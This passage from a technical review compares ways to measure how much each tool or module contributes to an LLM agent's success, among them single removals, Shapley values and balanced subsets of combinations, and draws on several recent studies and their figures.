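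One of the agents had 47 tools and had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used a command-line tool in 31% of its runs, so a rule based on call frequency would keep it. But removing that tool made no clear difference, because the agent could read copies of the logs in cloud storage. Removing the cloud-storage reader cut the agent's success rate from 93% to 5%, even though it still had the command-line tool. These figures come from only 64 experiments, too few to test each of the 47 tools repeatedly.

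Across the benchmarks, PRISM reduced the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9, and success fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers used call frequency instead of removal experiments, success fell to 69.5%.

PRISM is also trained to favour predictions in which extra tools never make success less likely. This reduces the number of runs needed, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that extra tools sometimes lower success and that their model smooths over such cases. PRISM is therefore better at finding tools an agent can do without than tools that harm it.

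### Sharing credit among modules and workers

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to four modules of an agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. In its benchmark, CapaBench, v(S) is the task success rate, and every combination includes all four modules. Llama3-8B fills each role by default, and the researchers test another model in every possible subset of the roles, which makes 16 combinations. A module's Shapley value therefore measures the gain from replacing Llama3-8B in that role, but not whether the agent needs the role at all.

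The most important module depended on the task. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four roles, success on formal proofs rose from 5.5% to 85.3%, and the action module got credit for 66 points of the 80-point gain. On operating-system tasks, the reasoning module got credit for 46 of 60 points.

Yang and colleagues also built agents by combining the highest-value modules from different models. On shopping tasks, the mixed agent scored 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. On mathematics, it scored 83.8%, but Qwen2.5-32B scored 86.6% filling all four roles. That gap could be chance, but there is also reason to expect such failures, because the researchers had measured each module only alongside Llama3-8B and other modules from its own model, not alongside the modules it joined in the mixed agent.

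*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a related idea to train a model to play two roles, a planner that divides a question and workers that search the web or run code. The training method, SHARP, scores a final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. To credit a worker, the software hides that worker's contribution to a finished run and gets a new final answer. In one run, a worker found that the answer to a historical question was 92%. With that result hidden, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker got full credit.

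The paper calls this an approximation of the Shapley value, but it is a single removal from the full team. If two workers find the same fact, both get zero, because the team can still reach the answer when one of them is removed. If each finds half of the answer, each gets full credit. Single removals handled these same two cases badly in the worked examples.

SHARP may still be a useful training signal. On 200 multi-step questions, it scored 50.8%, compared with 47.0% for a method that gives every worker the same reward. That gain is only about eight answers, and separate training runs can differ by chance. SHARP also scored 0.2 to 2.1 points higher on three other benchmarks. Calculating the credit roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained agent used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

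### When only one combination will ship

A designer usually has to choose one set of tools, but a Shapley value averages over many sets that nobody would use. *Feature Importance* (2023) raises this objection to using Shapley values to rank the inputs of statistical models. Most of the smaller models in the average predict badly, so it isn't clear why they should affect the ranking.

The formula gives equal weight to every order of tools, but not to every set. With eight tools, one eighth of the weight in a tool's Shapley value goes to the effect of adding it to an agent with no other tools, and another eighth goes to the effect of adding it to the other seven. A designer deciding whether to ship all eight tools or drop one needs only the second comparison.

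*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows how much unused combinations can affect a Shapley value. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B with all 32 combinations of five additions: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On 100 HotpotQA questions, structured reasoning had a Shapley value of +0.028 on the F1 scale, but adding it to the model with only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217. More than a third of its Shapley value came from adding it to the model with no other additions, which raised the score from 0.047 to 0.099. The 16 combinations without tools also lacked the command for submitting an answer, which helps explain why none of them scored above 0.1.

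In ten repeats, the loss from adding structured reasoning to tools was small enough to be due to chance. There is better evidence that the full set scores lower than tools alone, with averages of 0.177 and 0.233. This finding may not apply to stronger models, because the two scored almost the same with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Ranking tools by their Shapley values and keeping the top few can leave redundant tools in the set. *MinShap* (2026) explains that an input can get a positive value even if it adds nothing once all the others are present, and that the highest-ranked inputs aren't necessarily the best set. In the first example, the two search tools would tie, and a designer who kept both would have one more than needed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also finds the values of limited use when effects don't simply add up.

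An average over combinations makes more sense for a company whose customers each connect different tools to the same agent. Even then, the company would do better to weight each combination by how many customers use it.

### Testing a few chosen combinations

If two tools appear to overlap in the logs, the developer can test that pair directly. Running four combinations three times on each of 500 tasks takes 6,000 runs, and measures the effect of removing each tool, the effect of removing both, and the interaction. To check every pair among eight tools, the developer can run the full set, then remove each tool and each pair. That makes 37 combinations and 55,500 runs, about a seventh of the full experiment. The interactions would then be measured in an agent that has most of its tools, which is usually the agent the developer plans to ship.

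*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that changing one component at a time is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about a component. Developers often add components one at a time and keep whatever helps. The results of Liu's study suggest that this method would find the best combination on a set of maths problems, although Liu warns that it would not. Tools alone scored 22%, adding reflection raised the score to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best score of all. But the method fails for tools like the two that handle crash reports, because neither helps without the other.

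A balanced selection of combinations can reveal more than single removals without testing everything. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a simulator of underground rock and fluids:

- a search tool that finds documentation by meaning
- a tool that checks the agent's files
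- an automatic check when the agent tries to finish
- a page of notes about the simulator

They ran eight of the 16 combinations, with each addition present in four and absent in four. They balanced every pair of additions so that the others didn't distort the comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the files' similarity to correct ones averaged 0.880 with the search tool and 0.917 without it. The other additions changed the average by about 0.01.

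Ho and colleagues then tried three combinations without the search tool on ten harder tasks. The combinations scored 0.768 to 0.783, compared with 0.720 for the agent with no additions, mainly because the agent produced fewer unusable files with them.

Running only half the combinations means the design can't separate some of the interactions. For example, if the search tool and the automatic check had interfered with each other, the results would have looked the same as an interaction between the checking tool and the notes. Separating the two would require running some of the other eight combinations.
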